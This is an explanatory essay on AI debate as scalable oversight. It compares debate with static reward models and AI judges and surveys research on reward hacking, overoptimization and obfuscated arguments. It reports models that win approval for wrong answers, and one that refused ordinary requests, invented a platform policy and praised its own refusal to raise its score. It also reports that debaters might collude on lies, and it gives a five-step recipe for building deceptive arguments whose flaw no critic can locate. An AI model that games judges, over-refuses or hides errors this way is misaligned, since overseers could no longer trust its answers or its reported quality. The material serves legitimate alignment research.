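# Whether debate opponents and subclaim queries make judges harder to exploit than static reward models

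## Background: how a fixed reward model fails and what debate adds

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge, which may be a person or another AI, and the judge's verdict decides how much reward each receives. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train models. One hope is that an opponent will expose tricks that would otherwise get past the judge. These tricks arise in a simpler and far more common setup, where a model trains against a scorer and nobody comments on its answers.

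### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers, something scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a short program can do the scoring. Most tasks have no such program. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, gives the example of a coding agent whose code should pass its tests and also be maintainable. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that people cannot grade quickly enough when a single attempt runs to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

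Developers fill the gap with a learned scorer. The older kind is the reward model, and Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the usual recipe. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A network then learns to give every answer a number R, chosen so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

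1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than another has about a 73 percent chance of being preferred. The newer kind of scorer is an AI judge, a general-purpose language model instructed to rule on an answer or grade it on a scale. Either kind is a static reward model if its weights stay fixed while another model trains against it and no other party comments on the answers.

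### Why training selects for the scorer's errors

A scorer can be accurate on average and still make a poor training target, because training changes which answers it has to score. Suppose the score equals true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with the same spread. An answer that scores two points above average will then be, on average, only one point above average in true quality, and the other point will be error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) work through this case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and note that if random error were the only problem, true quality would still rise with the score, but more slowly.

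They instead attribute actual declines mainly to optimized answers no longer resembling the ones the reward model learned from. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. A model trained against it will then keep lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps.

An error in a reward model does damage only if the model being trained finds it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* with AI judges that compared mathematics answers with a reference solution. Some of these judges marked junk as correct, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 junk patterns, the researchers multiplied how often the starting model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation set in,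 the pattern with the highest product took over first, whereas the pattern the judge accepted most often did so in only 6. However, the untouched model almost never produced these patterns, so the researchers had to plant them in its earlier training data. Control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Exploitation also appeared only on hard problems, where a junk answer is often the only one in its batch to receive any reward, so the algorithm reinforces it strongly.

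Answers that exploit a judge can look reasonable. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on grade-school arithmetic against judges that saw no reference answer. In one problem, the model had to find how many pictures three children drew in total. It correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31, and a judge several times its size accepted the answer. When the judge and the trained model each had 1.5 billion parameters, the share of test answers the judge accepted rose from 78 to 99 percent over 150 steps, while the share that were correct fell from 61 to 43 percent. Training that model with the same recipe but with correct labels in place of the judge raised its accuracy by about five points, so the loss came from the judge's errors rather than the recipe.

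### The overoptimization curve

Overoptimization occurs when a reward model's score keeps rising during training while true quality peaks and then falls. Measuring it takes a very large number of quality labels, which are expensive to buy from people. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

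They optimized with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and with reinforcement learning, which, unlike best-of-n, changes the language model's weights. They measured how far each method had moved the model from its starting point using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the optimized model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. It is zero if nothing has changed. If a model now gives only answers that used to make up one in a thousand of its outputs, in their old proportions, the KL divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

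For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows. This bound is about 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 10 nats for 60,000. The actual divergence can be lower, and it is zero for any n if the model always gives the same answer.

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gain in gold score over the starting model. The measurements fitted two curves:

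- best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constant a sets how fast true quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors later reduce it. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b), and returns to zero gain at d = a/b. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or roughly 1,400 samples per question. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and falls more gently. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions on a new run up to n = 60,000.

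Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they allowed more optimization before true quality began to decline. In these experiments, the standard safeguard, a penalty on the KL divergence, only stopped training early. At any given distance from the starting model, true quality was the same with or without the penalty. These results come from GPT-3 models and a synthetic human, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold once models can actively manipulate the scorer.

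Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) refined this picture in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* by studying how much a developer gains from collecting more comparisons. They proved, for a simplified model, that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence and log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Results from experiments with M between 600 and 300,000 closely fitted the square root of log M. Protection therefore grows very slowly with more data. Across that five-hundredfold range, the square root of log M rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6.

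A larger scorer does not remove the problem either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models against AI judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that graded without first writing out any reasoning. All of these runs ended in severe exploitation, though with larger judges it set in later and performance peaked higher.

### One episode of debate training

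Debate training adds a second player. In the original proposal, both debaters state an answer and then take turns making statements. In most of the recent training experiments, a proposer answers and a critic attacks the answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Google DeepMind post, calls them Alice and Bob. Its experiments used competition-style mathematics, and an episode runs as follows.

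1. The proposer receives a question, reasons in private, and writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic receives the question and the visible solution, also reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. In a longer version of the game, the proposer writes a rebuttal.
4. The judge reads the question and the visible exchange, and rules on whether the proposer's final answer is correct. To smooth out chance, the researchers draw eight separate verdicts.
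5. The proposer's reward is r, the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, it earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
6. The training algorithm updates the debaters. Here a single model plays both roles under different prompts, so both sets of rewards change the same weights.

The game is constant-sum because the two rewards always add up to one, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The critic gains from every rejection, even of a correct answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this because developers would keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment. The rest of the exchange is there to produce a better training signal.

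The natural comparison for debate is consultancy, in which one AI argues to the judge with no opponent. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the consultancy judge reads only the proposer's solution, so the judge is a static reward model in the sense above.

The judge in a debate usually does not improve as training goes on. Kenton and colleagues froze their judge, a smaller model than the debaters, throughout training. Irving and colleagues also froze theirs in their first experiment, a game about identifying handwritten digits. They explained that training the judge alongside the debaters would require knowing the right answers, and debate is meant for cases where nobody does.

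Debate changes the judge's input. Under consultancy, the proposer's reward depends only on the question and the answer, so an answer that fools the judge today will fool it just as often at the end of training. Under debate, the reward also depends on a critique from a model that is itself learning, so an answer that wins now can lose later even though the judge has not changed. In the example of the three children and their pictures, a critic could write that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41, and the judge would have one sum to check instead of a whole solution to assess. If the critic misses the error, or describes it in a way the judge cannot follow, the judge is no better able to catch it than it would be without a critic.

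### An opponent and subclaim queries

Critiques of this kind take on the answer as it stands. Some designs go further and let the debaters take the argument apart.

With recursion, a debater breaks its claim into subclaims and the debate continues on one of them. This repeats until the disputed statement is simple enough to judge directly. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a count of the primes below a very large number. The proposer gives a count for each half of the range, the critic picks the half that is wrong, and they keep halving until the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime. Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of its opponent saved at an earlier point in the debate, and show the judge any answers that conflict. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how a research team at OpenAI added cross-examination in 2019, after debaters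 defending wrong answers kept changing what they claimed to have meant.

An opponent and subclaim queries are usually used together, since somebody has to choose which subclaim to attack, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Kenton and colleagues found less exploitation with a critic than without one, but their game had neither recursion nor cross-examination, so the result bears on the value of an opponent. Barnes and colleagues used both kinds of subclaim query, but their debaters were people standing in for AI systems, and no model was being trained. Their experience shows where judges lose track of arguments, but not how well the same rules would work against a model optimized for thousands of steps.

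### Stopped, delayed or moved

Adding either feature could stop exploitation, delay it, or change its form. If exploitation stops, the judge's verdicts keep matching the truth however long training runs, and true quality levels off instead of falling. If it is delayed, true quality still peaks and then declines, but later. If it changes form, the proposer gives up the flaws that the critic can point out and wins with flaws that neither the critic nor the judge can find, or the critic itself learns to win by exploiting the judge.

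Wolf and colleagues tested another remedy, collecting fresh comparisons every round and retraining the reward model on them. Overoptimization shrank over four rounds, with smaller gains after the third, but a small amount remained in every variant of the method they tried. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one junk pattern, and in all four the model went on to exploit a different one. A critic is more flexible than a fixed rule because it can respond to flaws that nobody listed beforehand, but it too lowers the judge's acceptance only of the flaws it exposes.

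The three outcomes are also hard to tell apart. A run that ends before any decline fits "stopped" and "delayed" equally well. An exploit that has moved can go unnoticed if it also fools whoever is measuring. Liu and colleagues ran into this when they switched to judges that reason before grading. The gold-standard model's scores rose throughout training, as if the problem had gone away. When the researchers read the outputs of one of the trained models, they found it refusing ordinary requests, inventing a platform policy that forbade them, and appending a note that praised the refusal. The gold-standard model gave these answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick.

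## The case that an opponent protects the judge

In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues, who research debate at Google DeepMind, hypothesize that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will eventually find and exploit its flaws unless something added to training prevents it. They propose adding an opponent.

Irving and colleagues based the original debate proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and left the question of where this holds to experiments. Where it does hold, an opponent should help the judge, because a liar has to keep a whole account consistent while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. The proposal illustrates this with a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The players may describe the picture freely, but each can reveal only one pixel. Suppose the honest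 player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar might answer that the green is a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest player can then object that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie adds something the judge can check, until a single pixel can settle the dispute. In informal play, the honest player usually won.

Irving and colleagues measured the effect in their game with handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, received only six pixels of each image and identified the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time when those pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9 percent of the games. That figure fell to 74.4 percent when the liar did not have to commit to one false digit in advance. The players could not lie about the pixels, and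 they chose their moves by searching through possible games, with no training. The result supports the claim about refutation only for near-perfect play in a very simple setting.

### Rewarding the worst case

Let J(y) be the judge's score for an answer y with no critique, and J(y, c) its score once the judge has also read a critique c. If both players play perfectly, the two training methods favour different answers:

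- A static reward model favours the answer that maximizes J(y).
- Debate favours the answer that maximizes min_c J(y, c), which is the score after the most damaging critique.

An answer that exploits the judge can have a very high J(y). But if even one possible critique convincingly exposes the exploit, the minimum over critiques is low and the proposer gains nothing from it.

Irving and colleagues expressed this contrast in complexity theory, replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm that returns yes or no. Reinforcement learning with a single agent then corresponds to finding an output that the judge accepts, while a debate with one reply corresponds to finding an output that the judge accepts whatever the opponent replies. They proved that, under perfect play, a debate whose length grows polynomially with the size of the question can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems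 that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE includes tasks such as perfect play in a board game of limited length.

*RLAC* (2025) applies the same idea to tasks with many separate requirements, such as writing a program that must handle every possible input. The program is correct only if it passes every test. Nobody can run them all, so the method trains a critic to propose a test that the program will fail, and then runs that test.

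A misleading but persuasive critique can also lower the minimum for a correct answer. Longer debates are meant to address this by allowing replies. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater recommends Alaska for a vacation and the other recommends Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. If the debate ended there, this bad objection would decide it, but the Bali debater replies that expedited service takes only two weeks.

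### A worked example

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and score 0.7 with the judge. Another 45 percent are plainly wrong and score 0.4, and the remaining 5 percent are wrong but score 0.9 because they exploit the judge. A developer picks an answer by best-of-n sampling.

Under the static judge, a single exploit among the n answers wins. The developer therefore gets a correct answer only if the sample contains at least one correct answer and no exploits, which has probability 0.95ⁿ − 0.45ⁿ. If a critic exposes every exploit, so that the judge scores all wrong answers below the correct ones, selection fails only when all n answers are wrong, and accuracy is 1 − 0.5ⁿ.

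| Answers sampled (n) | Average winning score, static judge | Accuracy, static judge | Accuracy, every exploit exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.44 | above 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.89 | 0.04 | above 0.99 |

With the static judge, sampling more answers helps at first because it filters out the plainly wrong ones. Beyond about four answers, the growing chance of sampling an answer that exploits the judge outweighs this benefit. The winning score rises throughout, so a developer who saw only the scores would have no reason to stop adding samples.

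The critic protects the judge as long as correct answers still score higher than wrong ones after the critiques, even if the judge is too harsh overall. If the critic's objections lowered every correct answer's score from 0.7 to 0.5, accuracy would still be 1 − 0.5ⁿ as long as every wrong answer ended up below 0.5.

### Conditions for protection

The example assumes that the critic exposes every exploit. In practice, the critic must find the exploit and explain it within the rules, the judge must believe the explanation, and both players must be trying to win.

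Finding the exploit requires a critic roughly as strong as the proposer. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger proposer may be able to tell lies the critic cannot refute, and they suggest using the same weights for both roles. Equal ability may not be enough if finding a flaw takes far more computation than creating it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note that the original theory let the honest debater compute for an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest debater can always win with a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially many. Irving and colleagues also suggest showing each debater the other's internal activations, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to prove to the judge.

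The rules can also stop a critic from using what it knows. In the digit game, players could reveal only pixels that were part of the drawn figure, so an honest player could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, and passing off a 5 as an 8 was one of the easiest lies. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words because critics exploited the judge when allowed to write more. They acknowledge that such limits may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

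A clear and correct critique doesn't help if the judge dismisses it. Irving and colleagues worried about false statements that a human judge already believes, since people tend to rate an argument by whether they like its conclusion. AI judges can also be hard to persuade. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with access to the correct answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn to convince the frozen judge of the right verdict.

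Finally, the critic needs an incentive to make the proposer lose. The constant-sum reward provides this in a single game, and Irving and colleagues advise against weakening it. If both debaters earned extra reward for appearing honest, they could agree on a consistent set of lies. Kenton and colleagues add that models which are already misaligned might collude anyway, so they rely on starting with models that do not collude. Training could also cycle. Both debaters might become honest, the critic might then lose the ability to expose lies because it no longer practices, and lying would again earn more reward. Keeping earlier versions of the opponent in the training pool can help prevent this cycle but is not guaranteed to.

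### Other ways to repair a reward model

Developers can also try to fix the reward model or restrain the language model that trains against it. The most direct fix is to retrain the reward model on new outputs. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, four rounds of retraining reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. The best variant pooled the comparisons from every round and restarted the language model from its original weights each time. When they instead continued from a language model that had already learned to exploit the reward model, later rounds often failed to correct it.

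Retraining can also target exploits directly. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a search for answers that score well with one reward model even though a measure of uncertainty suggests they are bad. In each round, the researchers added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, labelled as worse than ordinary ones, and after two rounds their search no longer succeeded. This is good evidence that the retrained model resists this particular search, but a different search might still find exploits. In video generation, *CoRe* (2026) goes further and continually refits the reward model on the generator's current samples.

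These methods all need labels that stay accurate on new exploits. Wolf and colleagues had such labels because they used a much larger reward model in place of people. Without them, retraining can teach the reward model to score the exploit highly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that an evaluator and the model it trains may converge on a form of exploitation that is harder to detect. A critic could help by pointing out flaws to the labellers, so retraining and debate can be used together.

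Another common repair is to average the scores of several judges. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical case for it: a model trained against a scorer close to the true reward will also do well on the true reward, and averaging can bring the scorer closer. How much closer depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider m judges whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The error of their average score then has variance

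σ² (1/m + ρ(m − 1)/m).

If ρ is 0.5, four judges reduce the variance to about 63 percent of a single judge's and sixteen to about 53 percent, but no number of judges can reduce it below 50 percent. Afrin and Shihab also proved that the scores alone cannot reveal errors that all the judges share. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores look exactly as they would if the judges were accurate and the answer were better.

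Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, saw this limit in training. They trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it based on how strongly four language models, including the model itself, agreed that its answer was correct. Accuracy rose and then collapsed while the reward kept climbing, because the model found patterns of reasoning that most of the four accepted. A critique has an advantage over a fifth vote because it can point the judges to a step they all overlooked, but only if at least one of them can follow that step once it is explained.

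Some ensembles use the lowest score instead of the average, which makes them resemble the max-min form of debate. But they take the minimum over a short list of fixed scorers, while a critic can search through every critique it can write. Wolf and colleagues found that this worst-case scoring benefited strongly from larger reward models. By the fourth round it came close to their best method, so it may be a stronger rival to debate than averaging is.

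Rentschler and Roberts had more success when they showed the evaluator the true answers to just 1 percent of the training problems. The collapse largely disappeared. Where developers can get some reliable answers, this takes much less work than training an opponent. However, the known answers in this experiment came from the same set of problems as the rest, while debate is meant for kinds of work where nobody has an answer key.

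Evidence is mixed on whether limiting drift from the starting model prevents exploitation. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty only acted like stopping early, and Liu and colleagues found that it did not prevent exploitation of their judges. By contrast, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment in which a KL penalty did prevent severe exploitation, as did a penalty on the size of the training gradient, which gave better final accuracy. But the judge in that experiment saw the true answer to each problem, and the model had been fooling it with piles of brackets and invented HTML tags. A drift limit is well suited to stopping such bizarre outputs but is less likely to stop a plausible wrong sum, which looks much like the model's answers before training.

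Limiting drift also limits real improvement. In the worked example, limiting drift means capping n. The best cap, four answers, gives an accuracy of only 0.77, and a developer who cannot measure accuracy would not know to choose it.

### Whether the critic keeps up with the proposer

Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than retraining or drift limits to keep working as models become more capable, because it uses the trained model itself to help the judge. Irving and colleagues had made a similar point about self-play, where the critic has to improve as the proposer does because its task gets harder. If the two share weights, the model can use what it learns about mathematics as a proposer when it acts as a critic.

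The experiments in *RLAC* support the need for a critic that keeps learning. On programming tasks, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent over three rounds, while a critic that trained alongside the generator stayed above 39 percent. A shortage of errors does not explain the frozen critic's decline, because the generator that faced the learning critic finished with higher accuracy, 93.3 against 92.1 percent, and so left fewer errors to find. Kenton and colleagues likewise report that, in preliminary runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than training with no opponent.

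A judge can still be exploited even if it improves along with the proposer. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts used the model's current weights to evaluate its own answers, so the evaluator changed with every training step. The model still learned to win approval for wrong answers, partly by repeating its final answer and declaring it the only logical conclusion. Nothing in that setup rewarded the evaluator for finding mistakes. A debate critic also draws on the model's growing abilities, but it gets more reward when the proposer's answer fails.

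The success of *RLAC* also depended on a reliable external check of each criticism, such as looking up a disputed fact, so the critic could not win with false criticisms. When random labels replaced the results of these checks in a biography-writing task, factual accuracy ended slightly below that of the untrained model. Debate replaces that check with a judge that can be persuaded. Training can make the critic better at finding flaws as the proposer gets better at hiding them, but a frozen judge gets no better at following the critic's explanations.

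## The case that exploitation moves to flaws nobody can locate

When an opponent catches most exploits, the proposer can gain from exploitation only through flaws that the opponent cannot point out. Training reinforces whatever still wins, so the proposer shifts toward these flaws without having to plan it. On this view, an opponent delays overoptimization but doesn't end it, and the exploits that remain are the ones developers are least likely to notice.

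In the worked example, even a few missed exploits can make selection fail. Suppose the critic now exposes nine exploits in ten. The rest, 0.5 percent of all answers, keep their score of 0.9. Selection then succeeds only if the sample contains at least one correct answer and no missed exploit, which has probability 0.995ⁿ − 0.495ⁿ.

| Answers sampled (n) | Accuracy, static judge | Accuracy, nine in ten exploits exposed | Accuracy, every exploit exposed |
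|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.92 | above 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 0.73 | above 0.99 |
| 256 | below 0.01 | 0.28 | above 0.99 |

With this imperfect critic, accuracy peaks at 0.96 with seven answers, instead of 0.77 with four. It then declines, falling below one half at about 139 answers, compared with 14 under the static judge. Between 16 and 256 answers, the average winning score rises from 0.72 to 0.84, so the developer again sees only improvement.

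Removing 90 percent of the exploits therefore lets the developer draw about ten times as many samples before the same loss of accuracy. The gain in KL divergence is modest. Its upper limit for best-of-n rises from about 1.7 nats at 14 samples to 3.9 nats at 139, whereas Gao and colleagues sampled up to a limit of 10 nats.

The example assumes that such answers occur and that they outscore correct ones. Both assumptions are needed for accuracy to decline. If surviving exploits scored 0.7, the same as correct answers, and the developer broke ties at random, accuracy would level off at 99 percent. A flaw that nobody can find lets a wrong answer score as well as a right one, but something else has to make it score higher. If the model cannot yet answer a question correctly, however, a convincing wrong answer competes only with unconvincing ones, so training will favour it even if it would not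 outscore a correct answer.

### Arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find

The main reason to expect such flaws comes from debates between people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a project in which people debated physics questions and the researchers changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win. Despite every rule change, a dishonest debater could often make an argument that contained a fatal error but gave no hint of where the error was.

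Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, and neither knows where the flaws are. A few wrong steps make the argument invalid, but it has so many steps that a simple search is unlikely to find a wrong one. The honest debater can only object that each step has a small chance of being wrong. For an argument to count as obfuscated, the honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that any flaw would have been found.

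*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the simplest case, in which exactly one subclaim is false and the opponent can only guess at random which one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats these arguments as the main way debate could fail to reach the result that fully examining the argument would give.

This undermines the purpose of recursion. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes explained that recursion relies on the debaters knowing where the mistake is, because a judge choosing which subclaim to examine would only be guessing. Debaters who do not know where the mistake is would also be guessing.

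### A recipe for building one

Barnes and Christiano give a general method for constructing an obfuscated argument:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50 percent likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim has enough substance to support your answer, and that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
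4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Repeat the procedure to defend these new claims.

After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has assumed so many false but reasonable-sounding claims that almost anything follows from them.

A version in formal logic shows how this hides the error. Let F be a false claim, and let A be a statement that both debaters consider equally likely to be true or false. The dishonest debater asserts A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is wrong. If A is false, it is the first, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. If A is true, it is the second, because F is false. The critic therefore has an even chance of identifying the error.

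The dishonest debater can then split either assertion again using a new uncertain statement, B. To defend A, the debater asserts "if B, then A" and that this conditional implies A. If A is false, exactly one of these two assertions is wrong, and which one depends on whether B is true. Two rounds of splitting give four assertions with one error among them, and ten rounds give 1,024. A recursive debate follows only one branch, so the dishonest debater needs only ten uncertain statements. A critic who guesses at every split reaches the error in one of 1,024 debates on average.

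According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), a dishonest debater can use a strategy that takes little compute but forces an honest opponent to solve an intractable problem. The hope behind debate was the opposite, that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

### The example of RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes that nobody has recovered. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate over whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater can show that it does without finding them, because a fast test can establish that a number is not prime. The honest debater also offers a proof that the test is reliable.

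The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims: RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and it has none above X. At least one claim must be false, but if X is well chosen, the honest debater can't tell which. If it could always tell, it could factor the number by halving the range about a thousand times. Irving and colleagues also halved a range in their example of counting primes, but they assumed that the critic could tell which half contained the error.

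The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest side, insisting that the proof of the test contains a mistake somewhere. The judge then hears each side claim that the other's argument has a flaw, but neither can say where.

A 2024 post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, extends the example to many subclaims. The dishonest debater divides the whole range into intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, so the critic may have to check them all, and recursion then saves none of the work it was meant to save.

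Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular argument would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that errors in a proof are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number, so failing to find an error is good evidence that the proof is sound, even though failing to find a factor is not evidence of anything. The rules could also ban arguments that look like the dishonest one. They are concerned instead about subjects where honest and dishonest arguments look alike, and they point out that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

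### How little the judge learns from checking

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and is either entirely sound or has a single flaw that makes it invalid. The judge can check 20 steps, chosen at random. If there is a flaw, the judge will find it 2 percent of the time. A judge who started out thinking that the two possibilities were equally likely, and who finds nothing wrong in 20 checks, should still put the chance of a flaw at

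0.98 / (0.98 + 1) = 0.495,

or 49.5 percent. To bring that chance down to 5 percent, the judge would have to check about 947 of the 1,000 steps.

The difficulty depends on how few errors can overturn the conclusion, as well as on the argument's length. Suppose the conclusion of a 1,000-step argument fails only if at least 100 steps are wrong. Twenty random checks would then miss every error in a false argument at most about 12 percent of the time, and finding no errors would lower the judge's estimate of the chance that the argument is false to about 11 percent or less. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the harder case, in which one error is enough, and its protocol is designed to prevent this situation. A claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the proposer says that exactly 50 do. One false report would overturn the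 conclusion, so the critic has to check all 50.

The judge could stop the exploits by refusing to believe long arguments that fail if any step is wrong, but it would also reject honest arguments of that kind. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes said that a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring anything that might be obfuscated. The difficulty, according to Barnes, has always been to avoid being fooled while still accepting correct answers that need long arguments.

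Barnes and Christiano also restate what debate can achieve in theory in light of this. The PSPACE proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters can run only for polynomial time, judges can trust only conclusions in a smaller class called MA. Roughly, these conclusions have a proof short enough to write out in full and check quickly, using some random choices. Debate can still help with arguments too long for a person to read, but not if they are also too long for the debaters to search.

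### The physics debates

The human debaters knew a good deal of physics, and the judges were crowd workers who knew little. To qualify, a judge had to answer five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. One debate question was about how the water level changes when icebergs containing different things melt. Others were about a circular train track and a ball on a string.

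Barnes and Christiano thought they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They drew several as trees, with each claim supported by the claims below it. At the early branches, nobody could tell which half contained the error, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than reading every claim.

The honest arguments were also long. Two had around 30 claims each when less than half of the tree was complete. The debaters' largest disagreement over any claim at the end of a branch was roughly 100 percent versus 96 percent. To side with the honest debater on such a claim, a judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

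Small differences like these matter because they compound. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent steps and each is 99 percent likely to be correct, the argument has a 74 percent chance of being sound. At 96 percent per step, the chance is 29 percent. A judge who knows little physics would struggle to tell a 99 percent claim from a 96 percent one, and the answer to the original question may depend on that difference.

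Part of the difficulty is that experts often know things they cannot easily turn into an argument. A physicist may trust a shortcut because it has worked on many earlier problems. Barnes told Filan that AI models will have similar intuitions from their training data. To justify an intuition in a debate, a model would have to show how well it had worked across all that data, but the model will not have kept the records. It would then have to construct a long argument unlike its own reasoning, and it might not be able to find an error in that argument either.

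This evidence is suggestive but thin. Barnes said in the same interview that the project had not robustly shown by experiment that the tactic works. The researchers had written a number of these arguments and found them convincing on review, but had not systematically asked other experts to find the flaws. In the 2025 comments, Barnes added that the honest debaters might have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. A few undetected errors do less damage when the conclusion doesn't depend on any single line of evidence.

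### Whether training would find these arguments

People who understood the weakness built these arguments deliberately. A model in training has to produce them by chance first, and Lyu and colleagues found that both how often a model already produces an exploit and how often the judge accepts it matter. If the model hardly ever writes obfuscated arguments, training might therefore favor cruder exploits, even if obfuscated arguments would fool the judge nearly every time.

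Debaters may well find easier ways to win before they learn to construct elaborate false arguments. Kenton and colleagues observed that late in debate training, the proposer leaned on mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic can also win by exploiting the judge, for instance with long critiques or bluffs. But competition mathematics is a poor place to look for elaborate false arguments, since the critic can read every line of a solution.

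Obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct outside special cases. Barnes now considers it plausible that the recipe fails for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organized. The recipe needs a steady supply of relevant, reasonable-sounding statements about which both debaters are ignorant. These may run out after a few splits if the critic knows the subject well. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly suggested that a lie spread over many subclaims may soon contradict itself.

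One of the post's writers replied that weaker forms are probably common. If the task is to find the best option, the proposer can offer the best one it has found so far while suspecting that more work would turn up a better one. In most such cases, though, a critic with more time or computing power could find the better option and win. Factoring is different because even a lot of extra work may produce no progress.

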